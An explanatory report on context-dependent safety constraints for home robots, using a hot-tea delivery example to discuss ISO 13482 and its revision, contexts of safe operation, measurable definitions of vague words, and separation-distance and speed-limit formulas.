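# Specifying and verifying context-dependent safety constraints for domestic robots

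## What makes a home robot's safety depend on context?

A domestic robot does housework or gives physical help to the people in a home. Its makers limit its plans and movements so that it does not injure those people, hurt their animals or damage their belongings. In a factory, an engineer can set most of these limits once, because the layout, the workpieces and the people near the machine change little. A home changes more, so a harmless movement can become dangerous within minutes, often without any change in the robot itself.

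Suppose an older woman with a tremor asks her robot for tea on a morning when her hand is steady. The mug has a lid, the floor is dry and nobody else is at home, so the robot can walk over at an ordinary pace and hand her the mug. If any one of these facts changes, the robot should act differently, even though she asks for the same thing in the same words. If a toddler comes in, the robot should keep the mug well out of the child's reach, or put it back on the counter until an adult takes the child away. If the mug has no lid, the robot should slow down and take corners wide, because tea can spill when the mug changes speed or direction. If the floor is wet, it should go round the puddle or leave the tea where it is. If the woman's hand is shaking, it should set the mug on the table by her chair instead of handing it to her.

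The changes also interact. If a toddler is in the room and the resident has a hand tremor, handing over the drink is likely to cause a spill, but the robot can't safely use the low table instead because the child can reach it. The robot needs another option, such as waiting for the parent or bringing half a cup with a lid on. A list with one rule per fact would miss this conflict even if every rule were right.

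Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, run a similar exercise on Tony, an imaginary robot that carries a hot drink past a person or a dog. If a chair moves into its path, Tony should reroute or stop. If a command specifies an unsafe speed, it should limit the speed or refuse. If the floor has less grip than expected, it should compensate or stop. These different actions all meet the same requirement, that the drink doesn't spill on anyone.

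### Robots in homes in 2025 and 2026

Judging by what their makers say, few robots now entering homes could make this delivery alone. 1X (2026), maker of the humanoid NEO, announced in April that its Californian factory had begun full-scale production. The first units went to the company's laboratory and internal home tests, and it planned to ship to customers within the year. On its order page, *NEO*, 1X offers early owners "basic autonomy", with scheduled sessions in which an employee remotely supervises chores the robot does not yet know. 1X also blocks cooking entirely at first, according to Smartmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech report. This ban is a safety rule that needs no context, but it also stops the robot from cooking when cooking would be safe.

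Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, began hiring out humanoid cleaners in July 2026. In KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city*, its chief executive, Alexander Koch, said that the company had eight robots, most of them used for development, and that a human operator and an AI jointly control each one. Figure, another American maker, placed humanoids in homes for early testing in late 2025, according to a lawyer's article on Mondaq. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports the company's later claim that its robots finished 56% of trials in 30 homes where they had received no training. The chores were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. The completion rate does not measure harm, and none of these chores involves hot liquid.

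Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, pointed out in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* that humanoids are heavy, can fall over and may thrash about as they get up. "You wouldn't want this thing anywhere near a child or a baby," he said. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, calculate that even a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time will make 100 mistakes a day if it makes 10,000 movements. Most mistakes with towels would matter little, but a single mistake with hot tea might put somebody in hospital.

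Two kinds of AI model do much of the interpreting in robots of this generation. A vision-language model takes images and text and produces text. It can report that the mug is full or choose "fetch the lid" as the next step, while separate software moves the arm. A vision-language-action model turns images and an instruction directly into movements. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin et al., 2026) divides such a model into an encoder that extracts features from the camera images, a language model that combines them with the instruction, and a decoder that produces robot commands. Together, these parts assign each possible action a probability, π(aₜ | o≤ₜ, l), where o≤ₜ is what the robot has observed up to time t and l is the instruction. Most of these models learn by imitation. Training raises the probability of the actions that demonstrators took, and the standard objective has no separate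 term for harm. Whether the robot slows down near a toddler therefore depends on what the model learned from the demonstrations or from the web images and text used in its earlier training. Some models also predict several actions from a single observation. This makes the motion smoother, but if a toddler walks in halfway through the sequence, the remaining actions don't take the toddler into account.

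### Hazard, requirement, constraint

*Context* here means the facts about the people, the home, the task and earlier events on which the safety of an action depends. A *hazard* is a possible source of harm, such as the hot tea or the moving arm. *Risk* is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The tea is the same hazard whoever sits in the chair, but the tremor raises the risk by making a spill more likely, and the toddler raises it further because a mugful of tea scalds a larger share of a small body.

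A *safety requirement* states, usually in words, the harm that the robot must avoid, such as "no hot tea may touch a person or an animal". ISO 13482, the international standard for personal-care robots, also covers animals where relevant. A machine cannot check that requirement as it stands. A *safety constraint* is a requirement made precise enough to check against the robot's plan, motion or state. For the tea, one constraint might be that the gripper stays at least one metre from any child while it holds liquid above 50 °C. These numbers are invented, and finding defensible ones is a large part of the work. The *specification* is the full set of constraints, each with the conditions under which it applies. For example, the one-metre rule applies when a child is present, and another rule, "release the mug only onto a table", applies for a person with a tremor.

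*Verification* means showing that the robot, or a model of it, satisfies its specification. *Validation* means showing that the specification expresses what people need in order to be safe. A robot can pass verification and still fail validation. For example, the robot might keep its gripper a metre from the toddler for the whole route, put the mug on the low table and leave. It has obeyed the one-metre rule throughout, because the rule applies only while the gripper holds liquid. The toddler then walks up to the table and pulls the mug over. Even a perfect proof of compliance would not have prevented this, because the rule did not cover a mug left within the toddler's reach.

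### From physical to semantic safety

Roboticists have traditionally treated safety as a matter of positions, speeds and forces. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit et al., 2026) calls this *physical safety* and defines it as avoiding an unsafe subset of the physical states of the robot and its environment. If x(t) is the state at time t and F is the set of unsafe states, the robot is safe as long as x(t) ∉ F at every t. F might contain every state in which the arm hits the door frame or the gripper presses too hard on a hand. This general definition underlies decades of work on control and motion planning.

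*Semantic safety* concerns harms that depend on what things are and mean, not only on where they are. Sinha and colleagues give the examples of serving peanuts to a person with an allergy, handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old and leaving a blanket on a space heater. A camera can measure the blueberry's size and position quite well, but the danger arises because a baby is likely to eat it, which can't be determined from geometry. In the notation above, each context c needs its own set F(c) in place of the single set F, and nobody can write down all the contexts. Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to list every semantic constraint, and extremely hard to define a state space that captures both the physics and the meaning of a scene.

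Physical and semantic safety have no clear border, because a semantic mistake still causes physical harm. Sinha and colleagues therefore place them on a spectrum with two axes: how much the safety judgement depends on context, and how much time passes between the breach and the harm. Knocking a mug of tea against a door frame is near the physical end, because it is wrong in almost any home and the tea spills at once. Leaving the mug on a low table is nearer the semantic end. It is fine when the resident is alone, but if a toddler is around, the burn may happen ten minutes later, when the robot is in another room.

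The two axes do not always vary together, though. Handing a full mug to a resident whose hand shakes is a mistake, while handing it to her neighbour is not, yet the tea spills within a second. Water that a robot drips in the hall and leaves there endangers practically anyone who walks through, perhaps an hour later. Delay seems to be common in semantic hazards, but it does not seem to be what makes them semantic. It still matters, because a check that predicts only the next second or two will approve the mug on the low table. Sinha and colleagues consider it an open question whether one family of methods can cover the whole spectrum.

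### From the requirement to the outcome

A robot can correctly identify what the context requires and still spill the tea. Tsai and colleagues describe six elements that must stay connected from the request to the physical result, and they emphasise that success at one does not ensure success at the next. Their example is also a drink delivery, so the chain applies to the tea almost unchanged. The table gives one possible failure for each link.

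| Link | In the tea delivery | One way to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Task objective | Bring the resident her tea | The robot takes this to mean "put the mug in her hand", although the table would do |
| Intended safety requirement | No hot tea on a person or animal | The designers thought only of the journey and forgot the mug after the robot lets go |
| Implemented representation | Rules, costs or learned behaviour that encode the requirement | The rule covers people and omits the dog |
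| Supporting evidence | Observations and records of the mug, the route and who is near | The camera last viewed the doorway 40 seconds ago, before the toddler came in |
| Permitted action | The plan or command that the robot selects or allows | After a failed grasp, a retry goes straight to the motors and skips the check |
| Physical outcome | What happens when the robot moves | The floor is wetter than the model assumed, the robot slips and the tea goes over |

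A passed safety check thus shows only that the action satisfied one representation of the requirement, given the evidence available at one moment. Verification can help considerably with the middle of the chain, but it cannot fix a requirement that leaves out the mug on the table, because a proof takes the specification as given.

Tsai and colleagues attach two conditions to their account. First, the parts of the robot that pursue the task must be unable to bypass the safety mechanism. One such mechanism is a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and changes or blocks it when needed. Second, the robot must have enough information, time and control to do something safe. Once the toddler has grabbed the mug, the robot may no longer meet the second condition, and in that case the aim shifts to limiting the harm.

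Even the safe response depends on context. Koch told CBS News that when something goes wrong, a Tau technician can put the robot into a safety mode in which it lies down on the floor. That may be sensible for a robot holding a duster, but a robot holding an open mug of tea would spill it as it lay down.

### Person, home, task and history

Whether an action is safe can depend on facts about the person, such as a tremor, an allergy or the age of anyone within reach. It can also depend on the home, which may have a wet floor, a low table or a dog, and on the task, including what the robot is carrying, how full it is and how quickly someone wants it. Relations between objects matter too. In one of Tsai and colleagues' examples, a robot has to move a desk lamp whose cord is looped around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of a table. The planned motion is free of collisions and the arm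 never touches the pitcher, but the cord pulls the pitcher off the table. A robot that recognises both the lamp and the pitcher can make this mistake if it misses the cord.

*History* is a fourth source of context dependence. Suppose the robot is carrying tea across the room when the resident asks it to answer the door instead. Its software can switch tasks, but the gripper will still be holding a hot mug. Tony, in the same situation, should secure the load first. The general principle in Tsai and colleagues is that safety obligations persist across tasks until the robot has made the surroundings safe, because cancelling a task doesn't undo its physical effects.

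History needs separate treatment because the robot often cannot tell by looking what happened earlier. In the same paper's example, Tony wipes up paint with a dark cloth, but is interrupted while rinsing it. Later Tony has to wipe a light-coloured chair. The folded cloth looks the same whether or not paint remains in it, and a task record that reads "cleaned" may mean only that cleaning was attempted. According to the paper, the restriction on the cloth should stand until a new observation, a valid confirmation or a trusted physical model gives grounds to lift it. Engineers can write "not until" rules like this in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold always, eventually, or until something else happens.

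The tea poses the same problem. A lidded mug that the robot filled two minutes ago looks just like one it filled an hour ago, but only the more recently filled mug can scald. A robot that keeps a reliable record of when it poured the tea can tell them apart. One that acts on the current image alone has to guess or treat every mug as hot. Treating every mug as hot is safer, but the robot will then interrupt the resident with unnecessary questions about cold tea.

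## What do safety standards settle, and what do they leave to each home?

The maker of a tea-carrying robot has to decide how fast it may move and where it may put a mug before knowing who will buy it. Much of the guidance comes from safety standards, in which engineers and companies agree on how to make a kind of product safe. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade body A3, told ZDNet Korea that standards are voluntary, but that companies have little choice once customers or regulators demand certification.

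ISO 13482 is the international standard most relevant to the tea delivery. Its first edition, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), covers "personal care robots" and deals mainly with three types. Mobile servant robots, such as the tea robot, move around and handle objects or exchange information. Physical assistant robots support a person's movements, and person carriers transport people. The standard does not apply to toys, medical devices, industrial robots or anything that travels faster than 20 km/h.

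### From hazard to handbook

The procedure comes from ISO 12100, a general standard for machinery. The maker decides what the robot is for and how people might foreseeably misuse it, lists the hazards, estimates the risk of each, reduces the risks and documents what remains. ISO tells the maker in clause 4.2 of the 2014 edition to pay particular attention to wrong autonomous decisions, users' differing physical conditions, people or animals that jump out in front of the robot, unexpected floor surfaces and uncertainty about the objects it handles. This list covers nearly everything that could go wrong with the tea, including the tremor, the dog and the puddle, so a maker could hardly claim later that nobody had foreseen these hazards.

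Risk reduction follows a fixed order. The maker starts with the design, for example by adding a holder that accepts only lidded mugs. The maker then adds protective measures, such as software that slows the robot when somebody approaches, and describes any remaining risk in the instruction handbook. ISO uses this order because design features tend to keep working, whereas safeguards can fail and people may ignore instructions. For example, a lid gives some protection to a toddler who can't read the handbook, even if the robot's camera has missed her.

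ISO's *Robotics* (ISO/TR 23482-2, 2019), a guide to applying the standard, says that the maker can change the design to make a misuse less likely. If the maker can't eliminate the misuse, it takes that misuse into account when setting the robot's intended uses and limits. A maker might therefore write in the handbook, "Do not use with hot drinks when young children are present." The procedure allows such a warning, but the toddler's safety then depends on whether an adult remembers it.

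The guide is stricter about decisions the robot makes for itself. The manufacturer is fully responsible for autonomous actions, and a user who operates the robot as intended is not responsible for any harm those actions cause. ISO based this on the low autonomy of robots at the time, most of which made only simple decisions. A robot whose vision-language-action model chooses how to deliver tea does not fit that description well, so its manufacturer will find it harder to judge in advance which decisions the robot can safely make.

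The guide also gives a risk assessment and a safety-related control system for each of five example robots. Two are mobile servant robots, one high-risk and one low-risk, so a robot's type does not determine its risk. The intended use can also change which standards apply. A maker that sells a robot both to serve drinks and to dispense a patient's medication should also consider medical-device standards. Anyone who alters the software beyond the maker's limits has to carry out a new risk assessment.

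### Where ISO gives a number and where it gives a word

Several provisions of the 2014 edition show how much the maker has to interpret.

| Provision | What ISO fixes | What the maker decides |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 1, scope | The standard excludes robots that travel faster than 20 km/h | Nothing, because the number is explicit |
| Definition 3.21.3, speed limit | The highest speed that does not create "an unacceptable risk" | What that speed is for each part of the robot |
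| Clause 4.3, risk estimation | The maker must use "appropriate" methods and show that the remaining risk is "acceptable" | The method, the threshold and the evidence |
| Clause 5.1, general requirements | The design must bring each risk below "a tolerable level" | What level is tolerable |

The explicit number does little for the tea. At 20 km/h, or about 5.6 metres per second, a robot would cross a five-metre living room in less than a second. The useful limit is the one in definition 3.21.3, which can be written as

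v_max = the largest v for which R(v) ≤ R_acc,

where R(v) is the risk at speed v and R_acc is the highest acceptable risk. ISO supplies the form of the rule, while the maker has to find R and choose R_acc. Under clause 4.1, whether a risk is acceptable depends on the application and the intended use.

In a home, R also depends on the context c, so the limit becomes v_max(c). The robot can carry a lidded mug through an empty room faster than an open mug past a toddler. A single limit for every home will make the robot slow everywhere if it is set for the worst context, and too fast for some people if it is set for typical conditions. The maker can instead let the limit vary with context, but then safety depends on whether the robot recognises the context correctly.

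ISO left out some numbers because in 2014 there were no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits in collisions. It expected a later edition to contain fuller figures for groups such as children and older people. It also warned makers to check whether data borrowed from certain machinery standards suit those groups. The 2024 draft of the second edition contains the same warning.

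The vague word "acceptable" is useful here because it lets the maker set different speeds for different loads. A fixed speed low enough for carrying open mugs would be needlessly slow for towels. But the word also lets a careless maker accept more risk than a careful one, and both can say they followed the clause.

### The second edition

ISO has not finished replacing the 2014 text. It registered the final draft for formal approval on 24 July 2025, and its project page, *Robotics*, still showed the draft in the approval phase in June 2026. DIN, the German standards body, also listed it as a final draft that month on its own project page, *Robotics*. Intertek, a certification company, already refers to "EN ISO 13482:2026" on its webinar page, *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, but ISO does not appear to have announced publication.

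BSI's *ISO/PWI 13482* gives the reasons for the revision. In 2014 the market was young and few people had experience of service robots in real use. The first edition therefore did not cover the needs of particular robot types well enough, and some of its requirements did not reflect what available parts could do. Salvini, Paez Granados and Billard (2021), in *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces*, had also called for a new standard because of gaps they found in the first edition.

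According to its public preview, the draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), covers service robots in personal and professional use, whether stationary, mobile or wearable, rather than only personal care robots. It drops the clauses on person carriers and adds clauses on cybersecurity, data protection and the use of lifts. It excludes cleaning robots and lawnmowers that have their own standards. The tea robot is still covered, but it is less clear whether the dog is. The 2014 scope included domestic animals and property "where appropriate", whereas the draft's scope is "limited primarily to human safety" and mentions neither. Later clauses may still protect the dog, but a maker who plans only from the scope could overlook it.

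The draft covers collisions and physical contact during human-robot interaction under separate headings, and the 2019 guide similarly distinguishes unintended from intended contact. When contact is intended, as in a handover, ISO advises the manufacturer to keep forces low enough to avoid pain or discomfort and to plan how contact begins and ends. Limits on force do not prevent a tremor from spilling tea during a handover. Both editions let the manufacturer decide what counts as "allowed contact".

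The draft also contains more on *functional safety*, the part of safety that depends on a control function, such as a speed limiter, working when needed. The maker works out how reliable the function must be from how severe the harm could be, how likely it is and whether the person could avoid it. A new annex of performance requirements is normative, so a maker claiming conformity has to follow it. All the annexes of the 2014 edition were informative.

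A seated resident can't easily get out of the way of falling tea, so she may need a more reliable speed limiter than an agile adult would. But a reliable limiter can still enforce the wrong limit, which is a failure of validation. To use invented figures, it might almost always hold the robot to 0.5 metres per second when the safe speed near a toddler is 0.2.

In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, argues that the revision sets no limits, proposes no testing methods and has no enforcement mechanisms that might deal with the complexities of people and robots working together. The draft does contain example methods for evaluating a robot's braking distance and its boarding of lifts, so the objection goes too far if it means tests of any kind.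 It is stronger in the case of the tea, because a braking test can't show whether the robot should leave a hot mug on the low table.

ISO prepared the draft under a request from the European Commission. One annex relates it to the essential requirements of the 2006 Machinery Directive, and another to those of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230. A maker can use these annexes to see which legal requirements the standard is meant to cover. Where a clause requires only an "acceptable" risk, the maker still has to justify its own threshold.

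### Robots that fall when the power is cut

Stopping is a common safety response, and it usually works for a robot on a wide wheeled base. A two-legged robot has to keep balancing, so it may fall on somebody if its power is cut. ISO is preparing a separate standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1. According to Franklin in ZDNet Korea, the working group could not easily agree on what counts as a humanoid, because designs differ in their arms, legs and wheels. It therefore grouped together robots that can fall when they lose power, including humanoids, four-legged robots and wheeled robots that balance.

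ISO approved the project in May 2025. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part and aim to publish the standard around May 2028. It will cover industrial mobile robots, and the working group is setting its scope to avoid overlap with ISO 13482. The standard will therefore not cover a humanoid in a living room, even though the resident faces the same fall hazard as a factory worker and may be frailer.

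The draft second edition of ISO 13482 covers instability during travel, while carrying loads and in a collision, as well as the control system that keeps the robot stable. The 2019 guide also allows a robot to reach a safe state without a protective stop, for example by adjusting its speed to the distance and relative speed of an obstacle. For a humanoid carrying a mug of tea, a safer response might be to keep its balance, put the mug on a high surface and then sit down. This takes time and requires power, which an emergency cut-off removes.

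### One product, many unknown homes

A manufacturer has good reasons to prefer generic rules. It sells one product to thousands of households and can't inspect every living room. A certifier can test one design with fixed limits, but if the robot behaves differently in every home, a test in one configuration is weaker evidence of how it will behave in another. Generic rules also require less perception. A robot that always moves slowly will be slow near a toddler it fails to detect, while one that slows down only for toddlers has to detect them first. 1X's initial ban on cooking also reduces what the robot has to perceive.

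A home has nobody to do the safety work that a factory does after a robot is delivered. A new American standard, reported in Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026), sets out the responsibilities of companies that use industrial mobile robots in daily manufacturing. A factory can appoint someone to train the staff and reassess the risk when the layout changes. The tea robot's owner may be the person with the tremor, and nobody reassesses the risk when her grandchild visits.

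ISO's *Robotics*, a working draft numbered 25874 on requirements common to industrial and service robots, describes an industrial environment as a workplace where public access is excluded or restricted, whereas service robots can be used with people of "any age or ability". Paul Yu, an engineer in ISO's working group on service robots, lists some of the consequences in Intertek's *How Robotics Safety and Design Shape Human Trust* (2026): children run suddenly, floors are slippery and curious people reach out to touch the machine. He expects a robot to be safe even when people interact with it "incorrectly".

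Some generic limits, such as a maximum arm force or a lidded mug holder, still make sense in almost any home. When the safety of a behavior depends on who is in the room, the maker has to state the conditions under which it is safe.

### A defined context of safe operation

In *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, Osborne and Hawkins of the University of York propose a way to state those conditions. They start from the principle that engineers can demonstrate a system's safety only within a defined context. Makers of traditional machines can rely partly on a human operator to cope with surprises. An autonomous robot may have no operator, so its makers need to understand the hazardous situations beforehand.

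Their *context of safe operation* has three elements. The *operational domain model* describes where and when the robot works and what it may encounter there. The *autonomous capabilities* are what it can sense, understand, decide and do without help. The *operating scenarios* are the sequences of actions and events through which it carries out its task. Engineers have to analyse all three together because a failed camera, for example, matters more when the robot is carrying tea through a dark hall than when it is charging in a corner.

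A complete description would soon become unmanageable, and most of its detail would have no effect on safety. Even if the engineers knew every relevant fact and each fact had only two values, n facts would give 2ⁿ combinations, which is 1,024 for ten facts and more than a million for twenty. Real objects also differ in size, colour, texture and transparency. Osborne and Hawkins warn that trying to classify everything in advance can lead to an over-engineered robot and to detection software that fits its training data too closely.

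They propose starting with a coarse description and adding detail only when a safety analysis shows that it matters. After each design decision, the engineers update the three elements, analyse them for hazards and write safety requirements.

Osborne and Hawkins tried this on a robot that delivers small packages around a university office. Their first description contained little more than rooms, corridors, a lift and forbidden areas such as stairs and toilets. The hazard analysis then showed that some objects might be hard for the sensors to detect, so the team added a cardboard box, a five-castor office chair and a transparent container. In laboratory tests under different lighting, no single sensor detected all three objects in every condition. From this result, the team derived a requirement for the minimum set of working sensors.

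The analysis also identifies conditions in which the robot has to restrict itself, which Osborne and Hawkins call a *reduced operational domain*. The robot can still work safely in these conditions, but with less freedom, for instance at a lower speed. In their example, a light level of 11 lux or less, together with a lighting failure and a broken infrared camera, leaves the robot effectively blind. The robot therefore has to monitor the light level, the lamps and the camera. It also needs some delay or margin before it switches back, or passing clouds could make it change speed repeatedly.

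For the tea delivery, the first description might contain only floors, furniture and "moving living things". That is enough for a rule against collisions, because the robot should avoid the resident, the toddler and the dog. When the engineers consider the mug left on the low table, they find that the robot also needs to tell a child from an adult and know which surfaces a child can reach. Another round might add the resident's tremor, which rules out a direct handover.

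For the puddle, the engineers would model the loss of grip and leave out the many ways water can reach a floor. The reduced domain might allow the robot to carry tea while a toddler is at home only if the mug has a lid and the robot can put it on a high counter. If the toddler keeps running in and out, the robot should wait until she has been gone for some time, because repeated starts and stops could cause a spill.

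The method reduces detail but still depends on the analysts. Osborne and Hawkins accept a coarse model but insist that the safety analysis be complete. If nobody on the team thinks about what a toddler might do with an unattended mug, they will not discover that hazard from the term "moving living things". Osborne and Hawkins acknowledge that they have tried the approach on only one application, that they built the models by hand and that the approach is not yet integrated with existing safety engineering.

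Unlike a home-robot maker, the team also worked in a known building, where it could look up the lighting design and test the kinds of furniture in use. A manufacturer can define a context for a class of homes, but someone still has to check whether a particular home belongs to that class. An installer could do this on the first day, and the robot could repeat some of the checks itself. The resident would probably have to tell the robot about upcoming changes, such as a grandchild's visit.

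## How can words like "close" and "carefully" be turned into measurable limits?

When the resident tells her robot that her grandchild is coming, she will probably add something like "be careful with the tea" or "don't get too close to her". Such instructions can fail to specify what the robot should do because they are vague, ambiguous or incomplete, and each problem needs a different remedy.

A word is *vague* when it has no sharp boundary. A mug ten centimetres from a toddler is close to her and one five metres away is not, but people hesitate or disagree about some distances in between. A resident who says "close" has no exact distance in mind, so asking her what she meant won't help much. Somebody has to choose a limit and justify it.

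An instruction is *ambiguous* when it has several distinct meanings. In "put the chemicals away", "the chemicals" may mean only the bleach or also the dishwasher tablets, and "away" may mean the cupboard under the sink or the high shelf that the toddler can't reach. The speaker usually knows which she meant, so the robot can ask, but it need not ask about every double meaning. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) counts an instruction as ambiguous only if its readings lead to different robot actions. It excludes requests where the choice is between interchangeable pieces of tableware, because a sensible assistant would pick one without asking.

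An *omission* is a condition that the speaker leaves unstated. "Put my tea on the low table" is clear, but it leaves out "unless the toddler is here". Defining "low table" more exactly would not supply that condition. The maker has to find it through a hazard analysis, or the robot has to ask what should change when a child arrives.

One sentence can raise more than one of these problems. *Bridging Language and Action* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a survey of robots that take spoken or written instructions, quotes a user of an assistive robot: "I have a trach and have to eat slowly". "Slowly" is vague, and the safe pace depends on the trach, a breathing tube in the windpipe, which the robot would not have known about if the user hadn't mentioned it.

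### Four ways to make a vague word precise

The simplest method is a fixed threshold θ:

close(a, b) is true if d(a, b) < θ,

where d(a, b) is the distance between two things. The robot software in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) decides in this way whether one object is "next to" another, and the researchers kept the threshold the same in all their experiments. The method needs only two positions and a number, but d depends on which points the robot measures between. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* compares one 3D position per object. *Differentiable SpaTiaL* (2026) instead takes the distance between the nearest points of two shapes and makes it negative when they overlap. If the robot records a person's position as the middle of her chest, a mug half a metre from that point may already be touching her hand.

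A fixed threshold is also the same for a seated adult and a running toddler, and small measurement errors near the threshold can make the robot repeatedly stop and start.

A *fuzzy* membership function replaces the yes or no with a degree between 0 and 1. One common shape is

μ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^((d − m)/s)),

where m is the distance at which the degree is one half and s sets how gradually it changes. With invented values of m = 1.5 metres and s = 0.25 metres, a mug one metre away is close to degree 0.88 and a mug two metres away to degree 0.12. The robot can slow down as the degree rises, which avoids a sudden change at a line. An engineer still has to choose m and s or fit them to examples. The degree is also not a probability of injury, and it does not tell the robot whether to enter the room at all. That decision needs a cut-off, which brings back the threshold. Derner used fuzzy rules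 as one of his comparison methods, with scores for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk in place of distance, and had to fit the centre of each curve to labelled examples.

A third method learns the threshold from people. They mark a series of situations as "too close" or "fine", and the engineer picks the θ that minimises

w₁ × (missed "too close" cases) + w₂ × (false alarms),

with w₁ larger than w₂ if a miss is worse. Corrections such as "back off a bit" can serve as labels too. Collecting labels takes time, but not a prohibitive amount: Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, needed about four hours to label 400 examples of multi-step tasks, although their labels concerned the right action rather than a distance.

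Learned thresholds may reflect what people find comfortable instead of what is dangerous. An adult may feel relaxed about a mug 40 centimetres from a sleeping toddler, even though the child could wake up and grab it. Corrections are also likely to be one-sided, since people complain more readily when a robot comes too close than when it stays needlessly far away. A threshold learned from one household's labels may also be wrong for another household.

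The last method calculates the distance from which a person could reach the mug before the robot can respond. It uses speeds, times and lengths instead of people's opinions about what "close" means. It fails when one of those inputs is wrong or when the formula leaves out the way the harm would happen.

### A distance for hot tea

For the requirement "keep hot drinks away from people", the calculation is

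S = v_p × (t_r + t_s) + d_r + r.

Here v_p is the person's speed towards the robot, t_r is the robot's reaction time, t_s is its stopping time, d_r is the distance it travels during both, and r is the person's reach. A robot that brakes evenly from speed v covers v × t_r before it brakes and v × t_s / 2 while braking, because its average braking speed is half of v. Every input in the table is an assumption for this example.

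| | Toddler | Seated adult |
|---|---|---|
| Person's speed towards the robot | 1.5 m/s | 0 m/s |
| Person's reach | 0.5 m | 0.7 m |
| Robot's speed | 0.3 m/s | 0.3 m/s |
| Robot's reaction time | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| Robot's stopping time | 0.9 s | 0.9 s |
| Person's travel before the robot stops | 1.65 m | 0 m |
| Robot's travel before it stops | 0.195 m | 0.195 m |
| Distance needed | about 2.3 m | about 0.9 m |

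This form of calculation comes from machine-safety standards. BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2024) describes ISO 13855 as the standard that defines human approach speeds and where to position safeguards around a machine. ISO published the current edition in November 2024. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the standard's formula as S = K × T + C. K is 1.6 m/s for a walking person and 2 m/s for a reaching hand or arm, T is the total stopping time, and C allows for how far a body part can pass the sensor before being detected.

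ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work beside people, adds the robot's travel and the uncertainty in the positions of robot and person, as *Safe physical HRI* (2019) explains. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) gives the version that assumes braking at a constant rate. The tea example uses the person's reach for C and leaves out the position errors, which a real robot would have to add.

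*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) reports that ISO took parts of TS 15066 into the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, its standard for industrial robots. Part 1 of that standard excludes consumer products for domestic use. A home-robot maker can use the same formula, but has to find and defend its own figures for a toddler's speed and reach.

The robot can use the 0.9-metre distance for the seated adult only if it detects that she is sitting and can detect immediately if she starts to get up. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) notes that the 1.6 m/s default applies when the robot does not monitor a person's speed. With that default, the distance would be about 2.7 metres.

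Faster stopping shortens the distance a robot must keep. In an example from *Proximity Perception*, an arm that reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops in a tenth of a second needs 0.24 metres, before allowances for intrusion and for error in the person's position. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) reports that robots can keep working about 0.2 metres from a person if they measure the person's pose continuously. If the robot carrying tea braked in 0.3 seconds instead of 0.9, the distance it must keep from the toddler would fall to about 1.4 metres, but the harder braking might spill an open mug. A lid would let the robot brake harder and come nearer. A humanoid's stopping time also varies with its balance and the phase of its step, so *Toward Certified Functional Safety* uses the worst measured time.

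Rearranging the formula gives a speed limit for any distance S:

v_max = √(v_p² + (a × t_r)² + 2a × (S − r)) − a × t_r − v_p,

where a is the robot's deceleration, here 0.33 m/s². The robot may do 0.3 m/s when the toddler is 2.3 metres away and 0.14 m/s when she is 1.5 metres away, and it must already be standing still at 0.8 metres. This is one way to fill in the context-dependent limit v_max(c) that ISO 13482 leaves to the maker. The context enters through the person's speed and reach, and the load through the deceleration.

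But the industrial formulas assume that a robot is harmless once it has stopped. That is reasonable when the hazard is a moving arm. If the robot is carrying hot tea, a toddler can still walk up and take the mug after the robot stops, so the robot also has to lift the mug out of her reach. If lifting it takes another two seconds, she covers three more metres, and the necessary distance rises to about 5.3 metres, which is longer than many living rooms. No distance is sufficient in those rooms, so the maker needs a different rule, such as carrying the mug above the child's reach from the start or waiting until an adult has taken her out of the room.

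### From a spoken rule to a controller

Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025), in *From Words to Safety*, built a system that enforces safety rules given in ordinary speech on a moving robot. A language model, GPT-4o, first turns each instruction into a short form with fields for constraint type, object, buffer distance, and maximum driving and turning speeds. "Do not go beneath tables" becomes a forbidden region, and "move slowly on the carpet" becomes a speed limit that applies only on the carpet. The model has to interpret vaguer instructions, such as "be extra careful near stairs", as some combination of distance and speed. It is prompted to request clarification if an instruction is too unclear or conflicts with another.

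The system then has to link the word "stairs" to the actual stairs, a step called *grounding*. One vision model recognises almost any named object but draws its outline roughly, while another draws accurate outlines without knowing which object the user named. The system keeps the accurate outlines that overlap sufficiently with the rough ones. It uses depth readings to place them in 3D and projects the result onto a floor map. Each rule then defines a set of forbidden states,

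F = {x : l(x) − buffer ≤ 0},

where l(x) measures how far state x is from breaking the rule. For a forbidden region, l is the distance to its edge. For "careful", Feng and colleagues take the larger of the distance margin and the speed margin, so a state is forbidden only if the robot is both too near and too fast. This makes sense for stairs, which a robot can safely pass at a crawl. It would not be enough for a toddler and an open mug, because she can grab the mug however slowly it is moving.

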